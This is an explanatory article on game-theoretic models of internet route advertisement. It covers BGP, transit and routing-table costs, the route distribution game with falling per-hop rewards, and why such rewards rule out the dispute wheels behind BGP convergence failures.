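# Game-theoretic models of internet route advertisement

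## Route advertisement, transit and the unpaid cost of a route

Game-theoretic models of internet route advertisement study why independent networks tell one another which addresses they can reach, and what they would do if somebody paid them for it. The internet has no central map, so each network learns about distant addresses from its direct neighbours, picks one of the routes they offer, and decides which other neighbours to tell. Those decisions cost money, and the best one for each network depends on what the others do, which makes this a problem for game theory. *Route Distribution Incentives* (Khoury, Abdallah and colleagues, 2009) proposed the central model, the route distribution game, in which the owner of some addresses promises its neighbours a reward for spreading the route. Each neighbour then promises a smaller reward to its own neighbours and keeps the difference.

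### How a route spreads

A network here means an autonomous system, which is a set of routers under one administration that appears to outsiders to have a single consistent routing plan. Internet providers, universities and cloud companies run them. A weekly count circulated through RIPE, the European network operators' forum, found 79,532 in October 2026. Networks exchange routes using the Border Gateway Protocol, or BGP. *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006) sets out the current version and defines a route as a block of destination addresses together with a description of a path to it. Engineers write a block as, for example, 203.0.113.0/24. The number after the slash is how many leading bits all the addresses share, so a /24 holds 256 addresses and a higher number means a smaller block.

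Suppose a company's network, D, owns that block and has a link to network A. A has a link to B, and B has a link to C. D sends A a route advertisement giving the block and the path "D". A prefers this route to any other it has received for the block, so it advertises the path "A, D" to B. B adds itself to the path and advertises "B, A, D" to C. When someone in C then opens D's website, the packets go from C to B to A to D, in the opposite direction to the advertisement.

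The path also prevents loops. The textbook chapter *Border Gateway Protocol (BGP)* describes an advertisement that travels around a ring of networks and returns to one of them. That network finds its own number in the path and ignores the route. News of a failure spreads in much the same way as routes do. If A loses its link to D, it sends B a withdrawal, and B checks whether it has stored another route for the block. If it has, it advertises that route instead; otherwise it passes the withdrawal on to C.

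Two features of BGP shape the game. A network advertises only routes that it uses itself, and routers forward a packet by its destination address alone. Once C has handed a packet to B, it goes wherever B sends packets for that address, and C cannot ask for anything else. So when every network has settled on one route to D's block, the chosen routes form a tree with D at the root, and the rewards in the game pass along its branches. Khoury and colleagues call the networks closer to the destination upstream and those further from it downstream, so B is upstream of C. (In the transit trade "upstream" usually means one's provider, which is a different thing.)

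Engineers distinguish the control plane, in which networks distribute routes, from the forwarding plane, in which they carry packets. The two operate on different timescales and have different costs. B pays to store and process D's route even if nobody in C ever sends D a packet, while B's cost of carrying traffic depends on how much C sends. The 2009 game models only the control plane.

### Transit and peering

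Advertising a route attracts traffic, which a network may be paid to carry. Under a transit contract, a customer pays a provider to carry its traffic to and from the whole internet. The provider advertises the customer's address blocks to everyone else so that traffic can reach the customer, and gives the customer routes to everyone else's blocks for outgoing traffic. Under settlement-free peering, two networks exchange traffic between their own customers and neither pays. Each advertises its customers' routes to the other but generally leaves out routes learned from its providers and other peers, since otherwise it would carry traffic for networks that don't pay it.

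Networks therefore already treat advertising as a commercial decision. A transit provider avoids advertising a route to a network it does not mean to serve, because it would then have to carry that network's traffic. Most networks do not face this decision on a significant scale. Of the 79,532 networks in the October 2026 count, only 11,176 carried traffic between other networks, and the rest, like D, were at the edge.

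Money also affects which route a network picks. Providers commonly favour routes through paying customers, but the simple version of the game leaves out this preference.

### What a route costs, and who pays

An edge network with a single provider needs only a default route, which sends all outbound traffic to that provider. Routers deeper in the internet have no default route, so they need an entry for every block that anyone advertises. Operators call these routers the default-free zone. When D starts advertising its /24, every router in the zone gains an entry. D pays A for its connection but pays nothing to the other networks whose routers store the entry.

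APNIC's *BGP in 2025* (2026), a yearly review from the Asia-Pacific address registry, explains why routing table entries take up expensive memory. A router has to find the right entry for each packet before packets start to queue, and an ordinary binary search through a million entries takes about twenty steps, which is too slow. The special memory that fast routers use can search all its contents in one cycle, but it is among the most expensive parts of the router. Buyers must also guess how large the table will be some years ahead, and if they guess too low, they have to retire the router early.

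In February 2008 Herrin estimated this cost in *What does a BGP Route cost?* An entry-level router able to hold the full table cost about $40,000, and otherwise equivalent equipment that could not hold it cost about $10,000. Herrin attributed the $30,000 difference to the table and spread it over a three-year working life and the 245,000 routes then in existence, which gave about $0.04 per route per router per year. Nobody knew how many routers were in the default-free zone, but operators' guesses centred on 150,000. Herrin therefore calculated that each advertised route cost the rest of the internet at least $6,200 a year, though these inputs give about $6,120. Herrin thought $8,000 more likely, because many routers cost far more than the entry-level model, and put the cost of the whole system at about $2 billion a year.

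Khoury and colleagues cite the $6,200 figure, which is best treated as a historical estimate from 2008. Four years later, Herrin (2012), in *$10k per BGP prefix?*, still quoted "the better part of" $10,000 but said that the source numbers had not been updated for several years. The method also divides a fixed cost by the number of existing routes, so it gives an average and says little about the cost of adding one more. Using the October 2026 table size with all other values from 2008 lowers the result to about $1,400, though no router in the calculation has become cheaper. A router with spare capacity can take another route at almost no cost, while a full one needs replacing. Whatever the amount, the network that announces a route does not pay the other networks for carrying it.

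The table has kept growing. As one reason for building their model, Khoury and colleagues cited growth of roughly 100,000 entries every two years and a forecast of 388,000 entries for 2011. Growth at that pace from the 2011 forecast would give about 1.14 million entries in 2026. The count circulated through RIPE on 17 October 2026 was slightly lower, at 1,083,516, nearly three times the 2011 forecast. Zsako (2025) noted in *Weekly Global IPv4 Routing Table Report* that the same series passed one million in September 2025. The exact count varies between networks because no two receive quite the same set of routes. These figures cover IPv4, the older address system. Its successor, IPv6, has a separate table, which APNIC put at 241,800 entries in January 2026.

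Much of the routing table's size is a matter of choice. At the start of 2026, just over half of the IPv4 entries were for parts of address blocks that a larger entry already covered. Routers follow the most specific matching entry, so a network with two providers can balance its incoming traffic by splitting its block and advertising each half more widely through a different provider. This saves the network money on transit, but everyone else has to store the extra entries. APNIC's review calls this a tragedy of the commons. Consolidation can remove many of these entries. The review reports that the US Department of Agriculture withdrew 3,122 entries on 1 November 2025 and was advertising 23 the next day, which covered about 3.1 million addresses.

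Operators have one crude defence, which is to refuse very small blocks. Herrin described a general refusal to carry anything smaller than a /24, and the October 2026 count reflects that limit, with 689,958 entries for /24 blocks and only 702 for the next size down. This filter limits the problem but puts no price on the routes it lets through. APNIC's review finds no sign that the table is outgrowing the available hardware, so the case for a payment scheme has to rest on who bears the cost.

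Payments for carrying traffic do not necessarily reward every network that passes a route on. Khoury and colleagues give the example of a new customer, D, that signs up with A. A earns money from carrying D's traffic, but the networks in the middle do not necessarily earn anything, and they still have to store D's route and pass it on. The example answers the objection that the control plane needs no incentives of its own because networks are already paid for the traffic that follows the routes they advertise.

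The reply is correct but incomplete. If A and B peer without settlement, B gets no payment from A for D's packets. But if A buys transit from B, more traffic for D may well mean more revenue for B. B's own customers also pay it for access to the whole internet, including D, so B has a reason to hold the route whatever A pays. The million entries in the table suggest that networks seldom need persuading to hold routes. The example establishes only that the cost D imposes on B is not tied to anything B receives, and that D has no reason to take that cost into account. In their companion book chapter, *Identifier-Based Discovery in Large-Scale Networks*, Khoury and Abdallah leave open whether the advertising game and the forwarding game could be studied together.

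### Game theory in one price contest

A contest between two shops can introduce the terms needed to work out what networks would do if advertising a route carried a price. East and West sell the same item, which costs each shop $1. Each shop sets its price at $1, $2, $3 or $4. All the buyers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. Eight buyers come if the lowest price is $4, ten if it is $3, twelve if it is $2 and fourteen if it is $1.

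The shops are the players. A strategy is a player's complete plan of action, here just a price, and the payoff is what the player ends up with, here the profit. The table gives East's profit and then West's, in dollars. It leaves out the price of $1 because neither shop makes any money if either charges that.

| | West charges $2 | West charges $3 | West charges $4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| East charges $2 | 6, 6 | 12, 0 | 12, 0 |
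| East charges $3 | 0, 12 | 10, 10 | 20, 0 |
| East charges $4 | 0, 12 | 0, 20 | 12, 12 |

A best response is the strategy that earns a player the most, given what the others are doing. If West charges $4, East's best response is $3, which earns it $20 by selling to ten buyers at a profit of $2 each. Matching West would earn only $12. If West charges $3, East's best response is $2, which earns $12, compared with $10 from matching. If West charges $2, the best East can do is match it and earn $6.

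A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Here, the equilibrium is for both shops to charge $2. They would each make twice as much if both charged $4, but then either could gain by cutting its price to $3, and the other would cut its price in response. Economists call this Bertrand competition, and two networks compete in a very similar way to supply a route to the same neighbour.

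Both shops charging $1 is also a Nash equilibrium, even though neither makes any money, because neither can make any by changing its price alone. So a game may have several equilibria. It may also have no pure equilibrium, which is one where each player makes a definite choice. Players may then have to choose at random with fixed probabilities, and if no player can gain by changing only their own probabilities, that is a mixed equilibrium.

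Suppose East posts its price first and West sees it before answering. West's strategy is then a list of replies, one for each price East might post. Backward induction solves this kind of game by starting with the last player to move. West would answer $2 with $2, $3 with $2, and $4 with $3. East can predict these replies, so it posts $2, which earns it $6, because any other price would earn it nothing. West matches the $2, and the feeble equilibrium at $1 no longer occurs.

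Backward induction also rules out empty threats. West could announce that it will answer a price of $2 by dropping to $1, and will otherwise reply as before. East then makes nothing whatever it does, so it may as well post $4, and West charges $3 and makes $20. These plans form a Nash equilibrium, because neither shop gains by changing its plan alone. But if East did post $2, West would give up $6 by carrying out its threat, so East has no reason to believe it. A subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes such cases by requiring the strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points it never does. Here, West's plan must include a sensible reply even to prices that East will not post.

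The order of moves matters in route advertisement because a network cannot pass on an offer before it has received one. The networks next to the destination, D, move first and the furthest networks move last, so backward induction starts with the furthest networks and works back towards D.

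## Writing down the game: offers, contracts and payoffs

Backward induction needs an exact account of what each network can do and what it earns. Khoury and colleagues set the game on a graph, where each point is a network and each line links two neighbours. One more point is the destination, D. The game concerns a single block of D's addresses. BGP chooses routes for each block separately, so a model of the whole internet would repeat the game once per block.

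### Offers and contracts

D promises to pay a neighbour the same reward for each network that comes to route to D through it, counting the neighbour itself. The smaller promises that networks make further out work in the same way.

Khoury and Abdallah illustrate this with a small network. D promises 10 to networks 1 and 2. Network 1 promises 8 to network 3, while network 2 promises 7 each to networks 3 and 4. Network 3 takes the offer of 8, and network 4 takes its only offer. Suppose networks 3 and 4 are end points, which use the route but don't pass it on. D then owes 20 to network 1, for networks 1 and 3, and network 1 owes 8 of that to network 3. D also owes 20 to network 2, for networks 2 and 4, and network 2 owes 7 of that to network 4.

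Networks pay only their direct neighbours. Several earlier proposals for paying networks relied on a central bank to allocate the payments, but here D deals only with 1 and 2 and need not know that 3 and 4 exist. Because BGP advertisements travel away from D, the contract needs an additional way for network 3 to tell network 1 that it is using the route. Otherwise, 1 cannot claim its second 10. Whether networks would report these numbers honestly is a separate problem.

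In general, the contract's payment can depend in any way on the promise and on which networks are downstream. Khoury and colleagues choose a fixed sum per network as a simple first case. *Sybil-proof Mechanisms in Query Incentive Networks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2013) calls a similar promise a "fixed-payment contract", to distinguish it from schemes in which each participant receives a fraction of what the next one gets. Paying by the number of networks makes it worthwhile to pass the route on. If D instead paid network 1 a flat 10 for holding the route, network 1 would accept the payment and not advertise the route to anyone.

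Each network decides which offer to accept and how much to promise each neighbour. The amounts can differ between neighbours, as routing policies already do. Each promise must be smaller than the reward the network itself receives, and the network makes offers only to neighbours that have not made it a competing offer. Khoury and colleagues prove that it is always best to accept the offer with the largest reward, using some consistent rule for ties. A network's strategy therefore consists only of its promises.

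### What a network earns

For a network i that has accepted an offer, the payoff is

uᵢ = (rᵢ − cᵢ) + Σⱼ (rᵢ − rᵢⱼ)(δⱼ + 1)

Here uᵢ is network i's payoff, rᵢ is the reward it receives under the offer it accepted, and cᵢ is its cost of holding the route, which is 1 for every network. The sum Σⱼ is over all neighbours j that accept i's offer. The reward i promised to j is rᵢⱼ, so rᵢ − rᵢⱼ is i's margin on that sale. The number of networks downstream of j is δⱼ, and the added 1 counts j itself. A network that takes no part earns zero.

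The first bracket is a network's payoff for having a route at all, and the sum is its payoff as a distributor. The four networks in the example earn the following.

| Network | Reward less cost | Earnings from distribution | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 − 1 = 9 | (10 − 8) × 1 = 2 | 11 |
| 2 | 10 − 1 = 9 | (10 − 7) × 1 = 3 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 − 1 = 7 | none | 7 |
| 4 | 7 − 1 = 6 | none | 6 |

D pays 40, of which 4 covers the cost of holding the route and 36 is profit for the networks. The amount D pays depends only on its own promise and on how many networks the route reaches. Of the 10 that D pays for network 3, network 3 keeps 8 and network 1 keeps 2. If network 1 had promised 5 instead of 8 and network 3 had still accepted, each would have kept 5 and D would have paid the same. The promises between networks determine who gets D's money and how far the route spreads.

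### A larger margin or more customers

Network 2 earns the most in the example, but it could earn more. Its promise of 7 to network 3 won nothing. A promise of 9 would have outbid network 1 and earned a margin of 1, raising network 2's payoff from 12 to 13. Network 1's payoff would have fallen from 11 to 9, so it would have had a reason to respond.

Network 4, by contrast, has no other offer. It would accept a reward of 1, which just covers its cost, because Khoury and Abdallah assume that a network which can break even takes part in the hope of future business. Network 2 could therefore raise its margin on that sale from 3 to 9. With both changes its payoff would be 19. Khoury and Abdallah label the example "not at equilibrium", and it isn't, because network 2 can gain by changing only its own choices.

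Paying a neighbour so little can be a mistake if the neighbour has potential customers. Suppose a fifth network can reach D only through network 4. If 4 receives 1, it can't pass the route on, because it has no smaller positive whole number to promise. If 4 receives 2, it can promise 1 to network 5 and earn a margin of 1, so it passes the route on. Network 2's earnings from its sale to 4 then depend on its promise as follows.

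| Promise to network 4 | Margin | Networks gained | Earnings from the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 14 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The best promise is 2, because giving up one unit of margin doubles the number of networks reached. Promising more would gain nothing, since there are no other networks to reach. If there were networks beyond network 5, network 4 would face the same choice, and network 2 would have to promise enough to make a generous offer worthwhile for network 4 as well.

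### Rewards for relaying messages

Khoury and colleagues borrowed the idea of shrinking promises from work on searching for information. One source is *An Incentive Mechanism for Message Relaying in Unstructured Peer-to-Peer Systems* (Li, Yu and Sycara, 2007), which studies peer-to-peer systems, where computers share files or services without a central index. A computer looking for a service sends a query to a few neighbours and promises each a reward if the search finds a provider through that neighbour. Each neighbour decides how many others to ask and what smaller reward to promise them, and the process repeats until the query reaches a provider or a limit on the number of hops.

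In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the promises along a path are 10, 8, 7 and 5, and the fourth computer is a provider. It receives 5, and the three computers before it keep the differences of 2, 1 and 2. In their scheme, the searcher pays for a successful search because paying for each relay would require it to identify all the computers in between and know what each had done.

A computer's expected payoff is its margin times the expected number of providers found downstream, minus a cost for every message it sends. The route distribution game keeps the margin but multiplies it by the number of networks reached, and it replaces the cost per message with a single cost for holding the route. As in the 2007 paper, a computer that receives several offers can choose the sender with the highest reward, and computers nearer the source act before those further away.

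In the peer-to-peer game the searcher pays, while in the routing game the payer is D, which wants other networks to find it. Payment per success suits D better than the searcher, because D benefits from each additional network that finds it, while the searcher needs only one provider but has to pay for every provider the search finds.

Li and colleagues could not calculate the equilibrium exactly, because the number of computers that a message reaches is partly random. They approximated it and ran simulations in which computers learned by trial and error. Most learned to promise 7 to three neighbours when starting a search worth 10 to them, and a computer that received 7 learned to promise 2 to three more. The second group thus kept a margin of 5 out of 7, which gave the next computers little reason to continue.

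### What the assumptions do

Khoury and colleagues assume that no link appears or fails during the game, so each network can count its customers once and be paid accordingly. If the link between D and network 1 failed after 3 had accepted 1's offer, the contract as written would not specify what 1 owed 3. Network 3 might also have preferred 7 from a reliable neighbour to 8 from an unreliable one, so the promises would need to cover a period of time and the chance of failure.

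The networks also have full information: they know the whole graph and can work out how the others will respond. Network 2 cannot fill in the table above unless it knows that network 5 exists and has no other route. Khoury and colleagues assume this so that they can ask whether an equilibrium exists before asking how networks would find it. The assumption is demanding, as Arcaute, Kirsch and colleagues explain in *On Threshold Behavior in Query Incentive Networks*. Studying equilibrium on a fixed network implicitly assumes that everyone knows all of it, while real participants know their neighbours and perhaps their neighbours' neighbours. Kleinberg and Raghavan, whose model of paid searches is the other main source for the routing game, dealt with this by making the network random and having participants choose before they know who is in it. In the routing game, a network without full information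 would have to guess how many customers a higher promise would bring. If network 2 did not know about network 5, it would promise 1 to network 4, and network 5 would have no route.

Rewards are whole numbers and fall at every hop, so D's 10 can travel at most ten hops. The first network receives 10, the second at most 9 and the tenth at most 1. If networks could divide money indefinitely, a small reward might travel any distance. D could promise 2, the next network 1.5 and the one after that 1.25, with each network keeping half of whatever remained above 1. Each promise would cover the cost of holding the route, so D could reach a network a thousand hops away by promising only 2. Khoury and colleagues call this "Zeno's Paradox", after the ancient puzzle about a runner who must always cover half of the remaining distance first. Whole numbers prevent it by setting a minimum fee of 1 for passing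 the route on. They also simplify competition, because the lowest promise that beats 8 is 9. With endlessly divisible money, there would be no lowest winning offer unless ties went to the challenger.

Every network has the same cost of 1, which equals the smallest possible reward, so any network that receives an offer can at least break even by accepting it. Once a network has accepted an offer, its own promises do not change the first bracket of its payoff, so comparisons of its strategies can omit that bracket. Khoury and colleagues often omit it on the grounds that it is always positive, but it is zero for a network that receives 1.

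Real costs are unlikely to be equal. By Herrin's 2008 estimate, holding a route would cost a network four cents a year if it had one suitable router and $4 if it had a hundred. If costs differed in the game, a network with a cost of 5 could refuse a reward of 4, and anyone who depended on it for a route would not get one.

Khoury and Abdallah's chapter uses a slightly more detailed version of the cost, in which every network with a route pays a storage cost and a distributor also pays a distribution cost, however many neighbours it sells to. If both are 1, the payoffs of networks 1 and 2 in the example fall to 10 and 11, while those of 3 and 4 stay at 7 and 6. The change matters most near the end of a chain. Under the simpler formula, a network that receives 2 can gain 1 by selling the route to an end point for 1. The distribution cost cancels that gain, so the network does equally well whether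 or not it sells. The game can then have several equilibria, including some in which the end point has no route. On a line of networks, Khoury and Abdallah get a single equilibrium by assuming that an indifferent network always distributes.

D treats all networks as identical, so it pays as much for reaching a small university as for reaching a national provider with millions of users. Its contract therefore only needs to count networks. A shop that delivers only within Spain would value some networks more than others, and its contracts would have to specify which ones earned a reward. Li and colleagues make a similar simplification by giving every computer the same chance of being a provider. They acknowledge that this assumption may not hold in a social network, where people learn which subjects their acquaintances know about.

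D does not bargain either. Khoury and colleagues assume that each network with a route is worth a fixed amount to D, and that D promises its neighbours exactly that amount. D therefore never makes a profit. In the four-network example, it receives 40 in value and pays out 40. It would do better to promise less. If D promised 2, networks 1 and 2 could each promise 1, and all four networks would still have a route, but D would pay only 8 in total. Fixing D's promise in advance is still useful, because one can solve the game for each possible promise and then work out which one D should choose.

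The payoff also omits the cost of carrying traffic, which Khoury and Abdallah leave for future work, so an extra customer always helps a distributor whose margin is positive. If carrying network 3's traffic cost network 1 more than its margin of 2, network 1 would be better off without the sale.

Finally, networks choose between routes by reward alone. Khoury and colleagues acknowledge that this is restrictive, since BGP allows networks to follow almost any policy. A network that favoured routes through its own paying customers might turn down a reward of 8 and accept one of 7. Choosing the highest reward can still reproduce some familiar routing rules. The largest reward comes along the path with the fewest hops if every network keeps exactly 1, and along the cheapest path if every network keeps exactly its own cost. In both cases, though, a formula determines the promises, so the networks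 no longer compete on price.

### Who moves when

BGP messages arrive at irregular times, and a network may change its route whenever a better offer appears. To analyse equilibrium on simple graphs, Khoury and colleagues instead use a fixed order of play. The networks one hop from D see its promise and choose at the same time. The networks two hops away see what the first group promised and choose next, and so on outwards. Each network moves once. Its strategy, like West's in the price contest, lists what it will promise if it receives 10, if it receives 9, and so on.

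The stages represent what each network knows when it chooses, so two networks can belong to the same stage even if they act at different times. The order also gives an advantage to networks near D. In the example, network 1 can promise anything up to 9, while network 3 could promise at most 7 even if it had a buyer.

This order of play cannot handle unequal costs because it assumes that the best offer always comes along the shortest path. Suppose network X can reach D in two hops through A, or in three hops through C and then B. D promises 10 to both A and B, and each network keeps enough to cover its own cost and promises the rest to the next network. A has a cost of 6, so it promises 4 to X. B and C each have a cost of 1, so B promises 9 to C, and C promises 8 to X. X would prefer the 8, but X and C are both two hops from D, so they both choose at the second stage. X has to commit before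 it sees C's promise, and it ends up with 4. Khoury and colleagues describe this as the main limitation of the fixed order.

On some graphs, the problem remains even when costs are equal. A could have a cost of 1 and still promise X only 4 to make a larger profit. Under the fixed order, C's better offer would again come too late. Khoury and colleagues argue that fixing the order misses no equilibria. This is clearly right for a line or a tree, where each network has only one possible route. But where routes of different lengths compete, the fixed order can protect a network like A from a rival it would face in BGP, where X could switch to C as soon as the offer of 8 arrived.

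## Checking that the networks settle on routes

Without the fixed order of play, a network can choose again whenever a new advertisement arrives, so the choices might never stop. Networks could keep switching routes even if no network changes its promises. They could also settle on routes and then find that a different promise would earn them more, which can happen when they compete around a ring. Khoury and colleagues deal with route switching first. This order makes sense because a network cannot work out what a promise will earn if its customers keep switching routes.

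### The stable paths problem

Griffin, Shepherd and Wilfong (2002), in *The Stable Paths Problem and Interdomain Routing*, reduced BGP to a problem about preferences. Every network except the destination ranks the paths it would accept and puts having no route last. Two paths can tie only if they start with the same neighbour. An assignment gives each network one of its acceptable paths, or none. It is stable if every network has the best path it can get from its neighbours, each of which offers only the path it uses itself.

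A network can rank paths by price, length, contract or anything else. In a stable assignment, a network may not have its favourite path, but it cannot get a better one while the other networks keep theirs. *Interdomain Routing and Games* (Levin, Schapira and Zohar, 2008) models this as a game in which each network chooses a neighbour to send its traffic to, and its payoff is the value it places on the resulting route. The stable assignments are the pure Nash equilibria of this game.

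### Three networks that never settle

Some groups of networks have no stable assignment of routes. *Implications of Autonomy for the Expressiveness of Policy Routing* (Feamster, Johari and Balakrishnan, 2005) works through a standard example with three networks, X, Y and Z. Each has its own link to D, but X prefers to go through Y, Y through Z, and Z through X. They accept no other paths, so X can go through Y only while Y goes directly to D.

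Suppose X and Y start with direct routes and Z goes through X. Y is advertising its direct route, so X switches to going through Y. That breaks Z's route, and Z falls back on its direct route. Y then switches to going through Z, which breaks X's route and sends X back to its direct route. Finally, Z switches to going through X again, Y falls back on its direct route, and all three are back where they started.

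| Event | X's route | Y's route | Z's route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | direct | direct | through X |
| X switches to Y, and Z falls back | through Y | direct | direct |
| Y switches to Z, and X falls back | direct | through Z | direct |
| Z switches to X, and Y falls back | direct | direct | through X |

Changing the order of moves would not help, because neither of X's routes can be part of a stable assignment. If X goes directly, Z will go through X. Y then has to go directly, and X would switch to going through Y. If X goes through Y, then Y must be going directly, which it does only if Z does not. But Z has to go directly, because X has no direct route to offer it, so Y would switch to going through Z.

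Other preferences produce more than one stable assignment. If X and Y each prefer to go through the other, either one can go directly while the other goes through it. *Exploring Multiple Converged States of Network Configurations* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes how this can surprise an operator. A customer has a main provider and a backup provider, and a fourth network connects the two. The backup provider uses its own link to the customer only as a last resort, so its traffic normally goes through the fourth network and the main provider. If the main link fails, everyone moves to the backup, as the customer intended. But the backup provider is a customer of the fourth network, which prefers routes through its customers. When the main link recovers, the fourth network therefore keeps using the backup route, and the traffic never moves back.

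Having several stable assignments can also prevent the networks from settling. Sami, Schapira and Zohar (2009), in *Searching for Stability in Interdomain Routing*, proved that if there are at least two, some sequence of messages will keep the networks switching routes forever, even though every network regularly gets a turn to update its route. Having exactly one stable assignment is therefore necessary to guarantee that BGP settles, but it is not always sufficient.

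### Dispute wheels

Griffin and colleagues found a pattern behind both problems and called it a dispute wheel. It is a circle of two or more networks, each with its own path to D (a spoke) and a path to the next network in the circle (part of the rim). Each network ranks the route along the rim and down the next network's spoke at least as high as the route down its own spoke. For X, Y and Z, the spokes are their links to D and the rim consists of their links to one another.

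If the preferences contain no dispute wheel, there is exactly one stable assignment, and BGP reaches it whatever order the networks act in. This remains true however many links fail, because removing links cannot create a dispute wheel.

The proof that a stable assignment exists builds one outwards from D. Each step finds a network whose best remaining path leads straight into the part already settled, and assigns it that path. If this continues until no unsettled network could have a route, the result is stable. If it gets stuck before then, some unsettled network has a path straight into the settled part but prefers one that passes through other unsettled networks first. The last unsettled network on that preferred path also has a path straight in, and it too prefers one through other unsettled networks. Following these preferences from network to network must eventually lead back to one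 already visited, and the resulting cycle is a dispute wheel.

Some networks with a wheel are still certain to settle, as Sami and colleagues point out. Griffin and colleagues give an example of a network with a wheel that has only one stable assignment, and has none after one link fails.

### How hard it is to check

Another option is to check directly whether a given set of preferences has a stable assignment. Griffin and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. It is easy to check whether a proposed assignment is stable, but nobody has found an efficient method for deciding in every case whether a stable one exists. Such a method would also lead to efficient methods for thousands of other problems that currently have none.

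Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a routing problem. The puzzle has variables and a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three conditions on the variables to hold. Each variable becomes a pair of networks that each prefer to go through the other, and the pair's two stable states represent true and false. Each clause becomes a group of networks with conflicting preferences, much like X, Y and Z, and the group can settle only if some variable's value satisfies the clause. The whole network has a stable assignment exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

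This assumes that somebody knows every network's preferences, but in practice these are private. Levin and colleagues asked how much information the networks would have to exchange to find out whether a stable assignment exists. In their construction, n senders can reach D by 2^(n/2) different routes through a chain of other networks, and each sender has a private list of the routes it likes. The senders form groups of three that keep changing routes, as X, Y and Z do, unless they can use a route from their lists. They all settle on the same route if it is on every list, but they never settle if no two lists have a route in common. However much computing power the networks have, telling these two cases apart requires them to exchange at least on the order of 2^(n/2) bits, a number that doubles with every two extra senders.

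The routes in this construction are unrealistically long, since their length grows in proportion to the number of networks. Levin and colleagues reply that the communication still outgrows any polynomial with much shorter routes, as long as their length grows faster than the logarithm of n. Both hardness results concern the worst case, and a small network like the one above is easy to check by hand. But the results are a good reason to look for a rule for choosing routes that can never produce a dispute wheel.

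### Why networks take the highest reward

The reward game has such a rule, which is to accept the offer with the highest reward. Khoury and colleagues derive it from the payoff formula. Suppose network I can accept 5 from K or 8 from L. Any promise it can afford out of 5 it can also afford out of 8. If it makes the same promises and keeps the same customers, each extra unit of reward earns it 1 on its own account and 1 for every network downstream. With two networks downstream, L's offer is worth this much more:

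(8 − 5) × (1 + 2) = 9

K's offer could therefore be better only if it brought in more customers. But a customer of I receives the same promise from the same neighbour either way, so it has no reason to accept in one case and refuse in the other. The same is true of its own customers.

BGP's loop check complicates this slightly. If I accepts L's offer, it cannot sell the route to L or to any network between L and D, because they are already on the path. K's offer might leave those sales open, but they would fail anyway because rewards fall with each step away from D. L must receive more than 8 to promise 8, and the networks between L and D receive more still. If I accepted K's offer, it could promise these networks at most 4, and none of them would take it.

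Without falling rewards, the rule can fail. Suppose L received only 2, had one customer of its own, and promised 8 to network I at a loss. Network I would earn 8 − 1 = 7 by accepting. If the game let network I make L an offer, it could instead take 5 from K and promise 3 to L. It would then earn 4 on its own account and a margin of 2 each on L and L's customer, for a total of 8.

The rule also depends on customers caring only about the reward. If a large customer of I's refused to send traffic through L, K's smaller offer could be better.

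### Why falling rewards prevent a dispute wheel

Khoury and colleagues cover this step in a sentence, but it is easy to write out. Suppose k networks did form a dispute wheel, and let q₁, q₂, …, qₖ be the rewards they would receive along their own spokes. Network 1 likes the path through network 2 at least as much as its own spoke, so that path must carry a reward of at least q₁. But network 2 receives q₂ on its spoke, and the reward falls by at least 1 at every hop along the rim, so network 1 can be offered at most q₂ − 1. Hence q₁ is smaller than q₂. By the same reasoning q₂ is smaller than q₃, and so on around the wheel:

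q₁ < q₂ < … < qₖ < q₁

This would make q₁ smaller than itself, so the wheel cannot exist.

In the three-network example, suppose D promises 10 to each of X, Y and Z. Y can promise X at most 9, so X uses its own link, and Y and Z use theirs for the same reason. Unequal promises from D would not restart the switching. If D promised 10 to X, 12 to Y and 14 to Z, and each network kept 1, then Z would use its own link, Y would route through Z for 13, and X would route through Y for 12. X could not attract Z, because it would have to promise Z at least 14 and would receive only 12.

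Falling rewards also limit how long settling takes. A round is a period in which every network hears from all its neighbours and then chooses. If D promises 10, only D can offer that much, so D's neighbours settle in the first round. An offer of 9 can come only from a network that receives 10, so any network whose best offer is 9 settles in the second round. The same reasoning applies to each lower offer down to 1, so every network settles within ten rounds.

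The reward has to fall strictly each time a network passes it on. If networks could pass on the whole reward, X, Y and Z would each have two offers of 10, and if each broke the tie in favour of its neighbour, the dispute wheel would return. The networks might still settle, with any one of them going directly and the others going through it. But if they all acted at the same time, all three would switch to their neighbours, discover that their paths formed a loop, return to their direct links and start again.

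Daggitt and Griffin (2021), in *Formally Verified Convergence of Policy-Rich DBF Routing Protocols*, study the general form of this condition. They call a set of routing policies strictly increasing if extending a route always makes it less attractive. Their computer-checked proof shows that such policies lead to the same stable state every time, even if messages arrive late, out of order, twice or not at all. They also cite a result by Sobrinho that no weaker condition on the policies guarantees settling on every network. BGP does not meet the condition, because under its policies extending a route can make it more attractive. The highest-reward rule would therefore provide a guarantee that BGP lacks, but it would restrict how networks choose routes.

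Khoury and colleagues state that routes settle under any strategies in the game, but this needs a qualification in BGP. The wheel argument requires each path to have a definite reward, which it does if every network's promise depends only on the reward it receives. If a network also adjusts its promises to match a rival's, the reward on a path can change while the network's route stays the same. Two rivals could then keep changing their promises, and a customer could keep switching between them. The game's fixed order of play prevents this.

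The guarantee also relies on the game's consistent rule for breaking ties. Yang and colleagues note that real routers may keep whichever of two equally good routes arrives first, which the stable paths problem does not allow for. If A and B both promised 8 to C, C would still settle on a route, but whether A or B got paid would depend on timing. If the link to A failed briefly, C could switch to B permanently.

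### Splitting traffic between routes

Another way to handle X, Y and Z is to let them divide their traffic. In *Scarf's Lemma and the Stable Paths Problem*, Haxell describes a fractional version of the problem, in which each network spreads a total weight of up to 1 over its paths. A network cannot send more along a neighbour's path than the neighbour itself sends along that path. For example, if Y sends 0.3 of its traffic directly, X can send at most 0.3 through Y. The result is stable if no network can move weight to a path it prefers.

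Let x, y and z be the shares of traffic that networks X, Y and Z send directly. X sends as much as it can through Y, which is y, and the rest directly, so x = 1 − y. Similarly, y = 1 − z and z = 1 − x. The only solution is x = y = z = 1/2. X prefers to send more through Y, but it already uses all of Y's direct half.

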